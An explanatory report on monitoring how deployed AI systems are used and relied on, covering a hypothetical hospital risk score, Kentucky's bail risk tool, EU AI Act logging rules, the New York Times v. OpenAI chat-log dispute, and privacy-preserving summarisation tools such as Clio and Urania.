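# Monitoring how deployed AI systems are used and relied on after release

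## What can change after release when the model does not

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system, or of its use, after the system has gone into real operation. Much of it is technical and tracks whether the outputs are still accurate, whether the servers stay up, and whether anyone has broken in. Use monitoring, the part concerned with people, tracks who uses a system and for what, how carefully they check its output, and what they understand that output to mean. It matters because a system's effects can change even while it behaves exactly as it did at release.

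Suppose a hospital buys software to spot patients who are about to get worse. Every hour, the software uses a model to turn each patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results into a risk score from 0 to 100. The model is a trained network whose weights determine which output each input produces. Nobody changes those weights for three years. A patient with the same readings therefore gets the same score in the third year as in the first, and rerunning the original accuracy test gives the original result.

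Nurses and doctors use the model as part of an AI system, which also includes its instructions, tools, filters, settings and interface. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a proposed framework for evaluating AI in the places where people use it, defines an AI system more abstractly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The list of parts is more useful for monitoring because each part can change on its own. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the hospital, which uses the system under its own authority. The provider knows when the weights last changed, while the deployer knows what happens on the wards, and European law gives each of them separate duties.

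The users may change first, while the scoring model stays the same. A hospital might try the software on one ward with senior nurses who attended the training, then extend it to every ward and to night shifts where agency staff do much of the work. The new users see the same score but know less about where it comes from.

The purpose can shift too. A hospital might introduce a risk score to decide which patient a doctor should see next, and a bed manager in a busy winter might then use it to decide who can go home. Nobody tested the model for that use, and a patient with a low risk of getting worse in hospital, with nurses nearby, may have a higher risk at home. The most capable general-purpose systems have a much wider range of possible uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever manages the risks of these systems has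 to look beyond the intended uses, and that most organisations have no systematic list of the ways people might misuse a system.

How often people check an AI's output can also change after release. Reliance means acting on the output, with or without checking it. For example, in the first month, a nurse who sees a score of 80 might retake the patient's blood pressure before calling a doctor. A year later, the same nurse might call at once because the score has usually been right, or ignore it because the last six alarms were false. Staff can err by accepting wrong outputs (over-reliance) or by rejecting right ones (under-reliance), and neither error would be visible from the scores alone.

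Users may also gradually change how they interpret an output and act on it, even though the output itself stays the same. This is called interpretive drift. For example, some staff take a score of 30 to mean a 30% chance of deterioration. Others learn from colleagues that anything under 40 is "fine", and over time they come to take "fine" to mean that the patient can skip the evening check.

Lastly, someone can change the defaults. The hospital's IT department might raise the alert threshold from 60 to 75, or have the screen open with "no action needed" already ticked. Either change alters the AI system without altering the model's weights. A provider could therefore truthfully report that the model is unchanged even though a nurse correctly reports that the software behaves differently.

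A test that scores outputs one at a time will miss most of these changes. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish a system's immediate outputs, which they call primary effects, from the secondary effects of those outputs on workflows, job roles and decisions, and from slower, cumulative effects on things like productivity. Their clearest case is the psychological harm that some people suffer from relying too heavily on chatbots, which they trace to patterns of interaction over time rather than to any single reply. Evaluators using their framework first ask the people in a setting what worries them. In the worked example, people at a school fear that teachers and students will defer to a chatbot instead of using their own judgement, so the evaluators look for observable signs of this, such as people reviewing content less. In the final stage, they continue to monitor for shifts in deployment.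 The school is a teaching example, so it illustrates how such monitoring might be done but isn't evidence that it works.

### Where use fits among the kinds of monitoring

The most systematic attempt to map the whole field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. Two of the workshops were small and invitation-only, and the third had 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted attendees' comments and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The table lists these categories alongside the invented hospital score.

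| Category | What it measures | A question about the hospital score |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do patients with high scores still get worse more often than patients with low ones? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives a consistent service | Do scores reach every ward on time? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including its quality and transparency to them | Do nurses check a score before acting on it? |
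| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Could an outsider tamper with the readings? |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and guidelines | Does the hospital keep the records it must keep? |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide downstream effects, such as effects on human flourishing | Does the score push some groups of patients to the back of the queue? |

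Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as starting once a system is in at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. They measure only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out measures of adoption, broader economic trends and indicators for society at large. Their scope therefore includes how nurses in one hospital handle the score, but not how many hospitals buy it. The question of who the users are is harder to place because it is partly about adoption, and they acknowledge that their categories overlap. They wrote chiefly with generative AI in mind, but consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of AI.

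Monitoring use belongs mostly under human factors, though the fit is slightly awkward. The guiding question for that category is whether the system itself is transparent to humans and of high quality. A hospital score could meet both criteria even if the staff who read it had stopped checking it.

Human factors attracted a wider range of problems than the other categories, and took up a larger share of what attendees said than of what the papers covered. Together, according to the paper, these results "could signal that human-factors monitoring is relatively underexplored". The caution is wise because counts of remarks and excerpts measure what people talk about, which depends partly on who was invited. About 84 of the 157 people at the large workshop described themselves as academic researchers. The reading list grew from a handful of papers picked by NIST's experts. Companies may be doing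 a good deal of human-factors monitoring that they never publish.

The specific gaps are more informative than the counts because they match the hospital's troubles quite closely. Attendees said they lacked insight into who the users are, and one pointed out that the stakes differ for children, care homes for the elderly, doctors and offices. Some users cannot be seen at all, because employees with an approved AI tool at work may still take certain queries to a different service through a personal account. Intent is another gap, since even Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations in bulk, cannot definitively establish what a user wanted from a request. Attendees also thought that organisations make too little use of telemetry, the data a product sends back about its own operation, as evidence of usage patterns. One attendee asked how to document "interpretive drift", used loosely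 to mean any change in users' behaviour that comes from using the system.

Users adapt to a system and developers adjust the system to its users, but few people study this feedback loop as a whole. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of 9 March 2026, lists this gap first among the few it highlights. Asking users directly could help, but an attendee said that, in their experience, people ignore pop-up surveys or only unhappy users reply.

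### Kentucky's bail judges

Seeing a change in how people use an AI system requires records of decisions made with it over years. American courts have several systems with such records, and judges there have long received risk scores for defendants. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on those scores, uses a notation that separates the tool from its use. The tool computes a prediction f(X) from recorded facts X, such as age and criminal history. The judge forms a separate prediction g(X, U, ε), where U is information available to the judge but not the tool, such as remorse, and ε is noise, such as the effect of fatigue. The judge's decision D can draw on both predictions and on other aims, such as deterrence. Freezing the model fixes f, but g and the weight a judge gives to each prediction can still change.

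Researchers know a fair amount about f. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite covered six tools for pretrial decisions and found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. (AUC is the probability that a tool ranks a random person who has the predicted outcome, such as offending, above a random person who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance.) They know less about D. The available studies suggest that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often overrule them.

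Kentucky is the best-known example. The state has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes the version introduced in March 2011. A court officer interviewed each defendant after booking and completed a checklist of yes-or-no questions, most of them about criminal history. The answers added points, with more points for more serious factors. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours the officer presented the case to a judge, usually by telephone, and gave the risk level but not the points. The judge then set bail in a few minutes. A checklist is much simpler than a neural network, but its point values have the same role as the network's weights, in that the same defendant gets the same level as long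 as they don't change.

On 8 June 2011, a state law began requiring judges to consider a defendant's risk level. It recommended that every defendant at low or moderate risk be released without having to post money bail. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Judges could still overrule the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk".

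Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, published the first study of the reform in 2018. She used an interrupted time series, tracking a rate over time to look for a break at the date of the reform. According to The Intercept's (2020) report of her findings, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and by more among low- and moderate-risk defendants. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also described judges as overriding the tool's findings.

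Changes in how judges used the tool may not explain the whole decline, because the tool also changed. Kentucky replaced the 2011 checklist in July 2013, while the decline ran to 2016, and the new scoring method could have moved defendants to different risk levels and so changed their recommendations. The law also brought several changes at once. Albright (2025), in a revision of the same paper, had to correct for changes in arrests, since the release rate can change if the police arrest different people, even if every judge decides just as before. An interrupted time series measures the combined effect of all these changes. Stevenson's numbers establish that a large effect on decisions faded within five years while risk scoring remained in place. She attributes much of the fading to judges' habits, which is plausible, but the dates alone cannot prove it.

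The evidence for the initial jump is stronger, because Albright confined the analysis to March 2011 through June 2013, when the checklist was constant. Compared with high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation, low- and moderate-risk defendants saw release without money bail rise by about 50%. Part of that rise might have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made them pay attention. To estimate how much, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there implied that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for cases near the high-risk line. Albright also checked people facing minor charges with no risk factors, since a judge would have learned almost nothing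 from seeing them labeled "low". Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too, when a default recommendation was attached to the same score.

Albright suggests that liability explains why a recommendation would move a judge who already had the score. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it. The 2024 version of the paper mentions medical professionals who hesitate to depart from a risk score for a similar reason, so the same may well happen in hospitals. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac point to politics to explain the later slide. Their 2018 report for the American Constitution Society, *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform*, argues that the way Kentucky and Virginia select their judges rewards looking tough on crime. Evidence from judicial elections fits that account and suggests that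 reliance can change for reasons other than the software. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a short economics paper on bail, shows that judges who are up for re-election become much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then return to normal shortly afterwards.

### What a monitor of use has to do

Kentucky also gives a fair idea of the work involved in following use over several years, which comes down to five tasks.

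1. Record what each user saw and did. Kentucky's court data contain the risk factors, the bail decision and the judge, but not what the officer and the judge discussed on the telephone. That is why Albright had to estimate how often judges had been using the risk levels, a figure that one extra field in the record might have supplied.

2. Summarise the records. Albright's data run to about 131,000 bail decisions in a little over two years, already far more than anyone could read, and a popular chatbot produces many times that number of conversations.

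3. Measure reliance and understanding, and do it for separate groups as well as overall. Stevenson found that judges' responses to the reform varied from place to place, enough to widen racial gaps, and a statewide average would have hidden that.

4. Explain any change by working through the rival causes. In Kentucky these include the new scoring method of 2013, a different set of arrests, the wording of the law and the judges themselves.

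5. Respond. "If anything is found, who can act on it?" asked one attendee at the NIST workshops. In Kentucky the legislature had written the recommendation, the court's pretrial service calculated the score, and each judge had the last word on bail, so a monitor who noticed the release rate slipping would have had three different doors to knock on.

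## Usage logs: what is recorded, how long it is kept and who can see it

A usage log is an automatic record of the events in a system's operation, including what each user saw and did. Suppose the hospital with the risk score now adds a chat assistant for its staff. A software firm built the assistant on a general-purpose model that another company trained and runs. At 2:10 a.m., a nurse asks the assistant whether the patient in bed 6 can skip the 4 a.m. check. The assistant adds the hospital's standing instructions to the question and sends both to the model. The model calls a tool that looks up the patient's risk score and returns 30. The model then answers that the patient is at low risk and could reasonably skip the check, and the nurse cancels it.

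Each of those steps produces information worth logging. The table lists eight fields and, for each one, the question about use that the hospital could not answer without it.

| Field | In this case | What nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:10 | Do staff check less at night, or less this winter than last? |
| Account or role | Agency nurse, surgical ward | Did people change their behaviour, or did different people start using the assistant? |
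| Input | A question about skipping a check | Do staff use the assistant for things that nobody tested? |
| Output | Low risk, could skip | Was the advice that the nurse followed right? |
| Model version | An identifier for the weights that ran | Could a new model explain the change? |
| System instructions | The hospital's standing text, with a line asking for short answers | Did someone reword the instructions and so lose a warning from the answers? |
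| Tools called | A lookup that returned a score of 30 | Did a wrong answer start with the model or with an out-of-date score? |
| What the user did next | Cancelled the check | Did the user accept the answer, edit it, override it or abandon the conversation? |

What the user did next is the hardest of these to record, because much of it happens away from the screen. If the nurse walked over to bed 6 and took the patient's pulse before cancelling the check, the assistant's log would look the same as if the nurse had stayed at the desk. Software can record extra events, such as whether the nurse opened the patient's chart or how long the answer stayed on the screen, but these are only hints. People open charts without reading them, and a conversation that stops after one answer may mean that the user was satisfied or gave up. The log also has to record whether the nurse ticked a box or the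 software ticked it by default.

The fields are also stored in different places. The cancelled check is in the hospital's patient records and the model version is on another company's servers, and nobody can link the two without a shared identifier. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges of monitoring deployed systems.

### What European law requires

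Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing (Annex III), and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I). The requirement applies to the sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to the products from 2 August 2028.

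For most systems, the article specifies what the log is for but not which fields it must contain. The log has to capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's post-market monitoring under Article 72, and to the deployer's own monitoring under Article 26(5). This general rule doesn't mention whether a person checked an output. The wording leaves room to argue that a ward's habit of accepting wrong scores is itself a situation that presents a risk, so the log must make it visible. But a provider whose system records every input, output and time could also make a good case that it complies, even though its log would not show what the nurse did.

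The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a camera feed against a watch list. Logs of these systems must show at least

- when each use started and ended,
- which reference database the system searched,
- the input data that led to a match, and
- who took part in verifying the result.

Article 12 requires logs to record human checking only for matches covered by Article 14(5), which normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The log need only identify those people, so two officers who click "confirm" after four seconds could leave the same entry as two who compare the faces for four minutes.

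Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, and Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a hospital whose software runs entirely on a supplier's servers may have little to keep. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

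The legal minimum of six months is long enough to reconstruct most accidents but too short to show how habits form. The effect of Kentucky's bail reform, for example, faded over years. If a hospital kept logs only for the minimum period and wondered in the third year whether nurses used to check more, it would have no individual records from the first year. The hospital could argue for keeping logs longer because the retention period must suit the purpose, but data protection law allows it to keep personal data only as long as it needs them.

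### Who holds which part of the record

The nurse's question passed through three organisations, and none of them can see everything that happened. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the information into three kinds, which tend to end up with different parties.

Model integration and usage information covers which applications run on a model, which industries adopt them and how many requests they send. It is usually held by the model's host, the organisation that runs the model on servers. Application usage information describes how people use one application in context, and is usually held by its developer. Impact and incident information covers what happened to people afterwards, and comes from incident reports, surveys of those affected and social indicators such as employment rates. In the hospital's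 case, the host might know that the software firm's traffic doubled in January. The software firm might know that night staff often ask about skipping checks, but only the hospital would know that the patient in bed 6 collapsed at five.

Stein and colleagues want governments to get these kinds of information linked, so that someone can trace an incident back to the use that preceded it and forward to a remedy. Their position paper reasons from other industries, where they describe monitoring as at least partly effective. Still, its account of why nobody currently sees the causal chain fits the hospital well.

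How much each party sees depends on how many roles it fills. OpenAI develops ChatGPT's model, hosts it and runs the application, so it can see everything the user does in the application, but not what the user does away from the screen. Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, a model developed by the French company Mistral, and other firms build applications on it. In such a chain, the application developer receives the users' data and the host also processes it, though the host's customers often expect it not to look at the data. Stein and colleagues note that hosts may still analyse the traffic anonymously for safety or commercial reasons. The end user sees the least. A nurse, for example, sees one question and one answer, and cannot tell whether someone changed the model or its standing instructions last week.

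Companies also differ in what they keep, and one company's rules can vary by product. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, described its rules in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). When users of ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro deleted a chat, OpenAI scheduled it for permanent deletion within 30 days. In the Enterprise and Edu versions, the customer's administrators decided how long content was kept. For businesses using its programming interface (API), OpenAI removed inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. Some business customers had Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI never logged inputs and outputs. OpenAI made exceptions for legal reasons and, for some deleted chats, security reasons.

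If the hospital's software firm had such an agreement, OpenAI could not go back and study the nurse's conversation. The only copies would be those the firm or the hospital had chosen to make. Business customers who handle the most sensitive material have the strongest reasons to ask for zero retention, so a developer's published figures on how people use its models may leave them out.

Staff who use a personal account create the opposite problem, because the developer has the record and the employer does not. The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) warns that an organisation whose employees use consumer tools for work may not control the retention settings or even know what the employees submitted. These gaps can also mislead whoever is monitoring use. If the hospital's log shows fewer questions about skipped checks, nurses may have become more careful, or they may be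 asking on their own phones because they know the hospital keeps a log.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so there may be no outside party with records of its use. Stein and colleagues point out that many people run such models on rented cloud servers, where a host still receives the data. But firms and private individuals can also run them on their own hardware, and it is difficult to collect information on use at scale from small, scattered hosts. For a single hospital, private hosting may be good for monitoring, since the hospital can log every field itself, but outsiders can no longer see how the model is used.

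Governments and researchers have the least access to usage logs. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking hosts for the size of the user base and the volume of requests by industry and region, and asking application developers for the intended use of requests and how far applications can call tools such as a web browser. They concede that some of these figures are coarse and that companies regard others as commercially sensitive. The figures would be useful for showing that hospitals had started to depend on a model, but they would not show whether anyone there checked its answers.

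### The New York Times and OpenAI's chat logs

A copyright case in New York is the most public test of how long a company should keep users' conversations and who should be able to read them. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other news organisations and authors brought related suits. One question is how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles in its answers, and the conversation logs hold the evidence.

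On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the order extended to chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy statutes required it to erase. Wang reasoned that data that would normally be deleted may matter for questions of bias and representativeness, and a few days later she declined to reconsider. The order covered consumer ChatGPT, the Team version and most API traffic. It excluded Enterprise and Edu customers, as well as zero-retention traffic, which left nothing to preserve.

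The general duty lasted about four and a half months. On 9 October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended it as of 26 September, exempted requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and kept a narrower duty for certain listed accounts. Later that month, OpenAI said it would keep storing a limited set of data from April to September 2025, accessible only to a small legal and security team.

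A second dispute concerned who could read the logs. According to OpenAI's own account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The plaintiffs later moved for 120 million, OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted. OpenAI then proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce the full sample, and the district court upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI says it has complied.

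OpenAI has a serious case for privacy. The people who wrote those messages have nothing to do with the lawsuit, and many of them had been told that deleted chats would be gone within a month. Removing names gives only partial protection, since a message that mentions a rare illness, a small town and an employer may still identify its writer. The National Law Review advises organisations to treat de-identification as a way to reduce risk, not a guarantee. A company might keep chats for the harmless purpose of studying how people use its product, and years later a court, a police force or a thief may want them for something else.

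Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, used this argument against OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". He was referring to data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only the data it needs and keep it only as long as it needs it.

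But the court's reasons for demanding the whole sample apply almost unchanged to monitoring. OpenAI's defence depended partly on how ChatGPT behaves across many conversations, so the ones in which it copied nothing were relevant too. A monitor who wants to know how often people accept wrong answers also needs the unremarkable conversations, because a rate can't be calculated from the bad cases alone. The National Law Review adds that when one side offers to run the search and report the results, it keeps control of the tools and of what counts as a match, and the other side may be unable to check whether anything is missing. A regulator who has to rely on a provider's own summary of its logs has much the same problem.

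The two sides are closer than they appear in the litigation, because measuring how often something happens doesn't require every conversation. For safeguards, the court relied on the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the material. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample of 20 million is at most about 0.1% of them. Yet a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear around 2,000 times in a random sample of that size, and chance alone would typically move the count by only about 45 either way. A company could therefore delete nearly all its logs and lose very little of its ability to study common patterns of use. Automated summaries may reduce the exposure further by sparing people from reading the chats. Sampling is less suited to studying rare harms and single incidents, because the one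 conversation that matters will probably not be in the sample.

All of this assumes that the sample is random, but deletion can bias it. Suppose one conversation in ten is about health, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest. Health would then make up just under 6% of the surviving logs, and drawing a bigger sample from them wouldn't correct the error. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the 20 million chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so how well they represent actual use depends on which chats had been deleted before OpenAI drew the sample.

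That question is now part of the lawsuit. In a motion of 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations or compressing them so that they couldn't be searched, replacing millions of the logs the plaintiffs had asked for, and redacting the rest until they were unusable. They want the court to forbid OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. An OpenAI spokesperson called these "blatantly false allegations" and accused the newspaper of invading the privacy of people unconnected with the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), an Associated Press story. The plaintiffs have an interest in discrediting the sample, and much of the testimony they quote is blacked out in the public version, so outsiders can't yet judge who is right.

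The motion appears to be undecided. OpenAI's running account of the case lists no ruling on it as of late November 2026, and the company would have had good reason to list a win. In March, Wang had already ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The main question, whether training on the articles was fair use, was awaiting a ruling at the start of November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

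OpenAI's staff read far fewer conversations than a court can demand. In November 2025, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, described plans under which only conversations involving serious misuse or critical risks, such as threats to someone's life or plans to harm others, might go to a small team of reviewers. This limit is sensible for privacy, but it means the team would never see a conversation in which a nurse politely accepts a wrong answer, because nothing in it looks like misuse.

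### Logging people at work

At work, a record of what the user did next also shows how an employee does the job, so employees have good reason to object to it. A manager who can see every override can ask a nurse to explain each one, and the easiest way for the nurse to avoid this is to follow the assistant's suggestions. A log that the hospital set up to detect over-reliance would then encourage it. The wish to share the blame, which Albright suspected in Kentucky's judges, would push nurses in the same direction.

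But patients have a claim too. The family of the patient in bed 6 will want to know whether anyone looked at the patient before cancelling the check, and the hospital can't correct a dangerous habit it can't see. The record may also protect a nurse who is wrongly blamed, by proving that she did check.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. It doesn't require employers to get their consent or to tell them which of the workers' actions will be logged. National employment law may require more.

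The safeguards that satisfied the New York court also work less well on a ward. Removing names from 20 million chats hides the writers fairly well, but a surgical ward may have only two nurses on at night, and anyone with the rota can work out who asked a question at 2:10 a.m. A rule that managers may see only group figures, and may not use the log for discipline, would probably protect staff better than removing names. The hospital could also record only the week of each entry, but then it couldn't tell whether staff check less at night.

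## Summarising millions of conversations without reading them

No company can employ enough people to read millions of conversations a day, and most users would object if it tried. Providers instead have a model process each conversation and show people only the totals. The best-documented tool for this is Anthropic's Clio. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explained how the tool works and used it to study a million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot.

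Suppose a nurse uses a personal Claude account to ask whether a stable patient can skip the 4 a.m. check. Clio would handle the conversation in six steps.

1. **Sample conversations.** Clio draws a random sample, so most users' conversations never enter the analysis, but an unusual kind of conversation may be missing too. The sampling method also affects the results. Drawing whole conversations gives long and short ones equal weight, while drawing single replies and keeping the conversation around each one favours long ones. Tamkin and colleagues used both methods in different analyses.

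2. **Extract attributes.** A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences and without names or places. The nurse's conversation might become "The user asked for advice on skipping an overnight patient check." The hospital's name is gone, but sarcasm may be lost as well, and summaries of long conversations sometimes leave out some of the requests.

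3. **Group similar ones.** Software turns each summary into 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then sorts them into groups. Analysts now deal with groups instead of individuals. But each conversation goes into only one group, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics.

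4. **Label the groups.** A model receives 50 summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description without private details. A title as broad as "Answer clinical questions" would hide the skipped checks.

5. **Drop small groups.** Clio removes groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. This protects a 15-person business, say, but it also removes rare uses that a monitor may badly want to know about.

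6. **Show only totals.** Analysts see each group's title, description and size, and can break it down by attributes such as language. They can't open a conversation to check that the title fits.

In Anthropic's own test, a model used as a privacy grader found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, about 1.5% of their summaries and none of the group descriptions. The grader was right on 98% of a separate set of difficult examples. These results are good, but they depend on models following instructions and don't guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

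Anthropic also relaxes some of the protections when it looks for misuse. It keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. This is how Tamkin and colleagues found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. The privacy of a Clio analysis therefore depends on how the company runs it.

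Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and uses this kind of analysis routinely, including for its Economic Index and for research on how chatbots may weaken users' judgement. One recent Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people.

### Sorting ChatGPT messages into fixed categories

Clio's groups come from the conversations themselves, so analysts can discover uses that nobody thought to look for. But two runs on the same data produce different groups. If a group about patient care grew by 20% between two runs, the growth might have come from the sorting alone. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and to use the groups to see what each category contains.

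For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and picked one user message from each. Software removed personal details, then models sorted each message into fixed categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher saw the text.

| Question about the message | Categories | Main result |
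|---|---|---|
| Is it for work? | Likely or unlikely | Non-work messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025 |
| What is the topic? | 24 topics, combined into seven | By mid-2025, practical guidance had about 29%, and seeking information and writing about 24% each |
| What does the user want? | Asking, doing or expressing | 49% asked for information or advice, 40% wanted a task done and 11% expressed something |
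| Which work activity does it match? | 332 activities from a US government database of jobs | Getting, interpreting and recording information made up about 45% |
| Was the user satisfied? | Good, bad or unknown | By July 2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones |

The last question seems the most useful for monitoring, but the model judges only whether the user's next message expresses satisfaction or dissatisfaction, not whether ChatGPT helped. If a nurse thanked ChatGPT for a wrong answer, the model would probably count the interaction as good.

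Chatterji and colleagues also excluded from their sample business and education accounts, users who gave their age as under 18, people who weren't logged in and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. They left out deleted conversations too, which could bias the results, as it could with the sample of chats in the New York lawsuit.

### Adding a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much the published results can depend on any one record, such as a conversation. Formally, a method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ for every set of possible results E and any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

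*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that summarises conversations under this guarantee. Like Clio, it starts with a short summary of each conversation, but it adds random noise when it forms the groups and counts their members. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the group's description. That model doesn't receive the conversations, so it can't leak a patient's name by failing to follow an instruction.

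Liu and colleagues measured how much the privacy guarantee reduces coverage on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They ran a simplified copy of Clio without the guarantee and checked what share of its topics Urania also found. Urania found 91% with no noise, then 72%, 46%, 27% and 8% as the privacy setting went from weakest to strongest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest.

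Between the two weakest settings, the number of summaries fell by only 11%, but the share of topics found fell by more than a third. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy grouping systematically leaves out some kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Small topics would probably disappear first, so a monitor would lose the nurses' questions about skipped checks long before losing homework help.

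The settings are also less private than their names suggest. The ε values of the separate steps add up to 5 at the setting Liu and colleagues call "high privacy" and to 17 at "very low privacy". Leaving δ aside, an ε of 5 means one conversation could make a given result up to about 150 times more or less likely. At 17, the limit is about 24 million times, which on its own is almost no guarantee. These are worst cases, and the real leakage may be much smaller. Still, in this experiment Urania gave a meaningful formal guarantee only where it lost most of the topics. It should lose fewer with a larger dataset, because the noise matters less in bigger groups.

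Models that compared the two systems' summaries chose Urania's 62 to 70% of the time. But both systems scored poorly when a model rated the summaries separately from 1 to 5, averaging below 1.4. The privacy guarantee applies only to individual conversations, so someone who has discussed the same illness in 50 chats gets less protection than the ε suggests. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work.

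*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) describes how Google has since applied Urania to real requests for making and editing images. *SHIP* (2026) proposes a newer method and points out that earlier ones mostly analyse one attribute at a time. They could count conversations held at night and conversations about skipped checks, but couldn't show how many were both.

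### Whether the categories are right

Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations alongside their Clio summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. On average, they found that about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there, though many of these mismatches were subtle. In a larger test, Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations with known topics in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Claude both wrote and sorted those conversations, which may have made the task easier than real use. Accuracy fell to 84% on invented conversations about harmful subjects.

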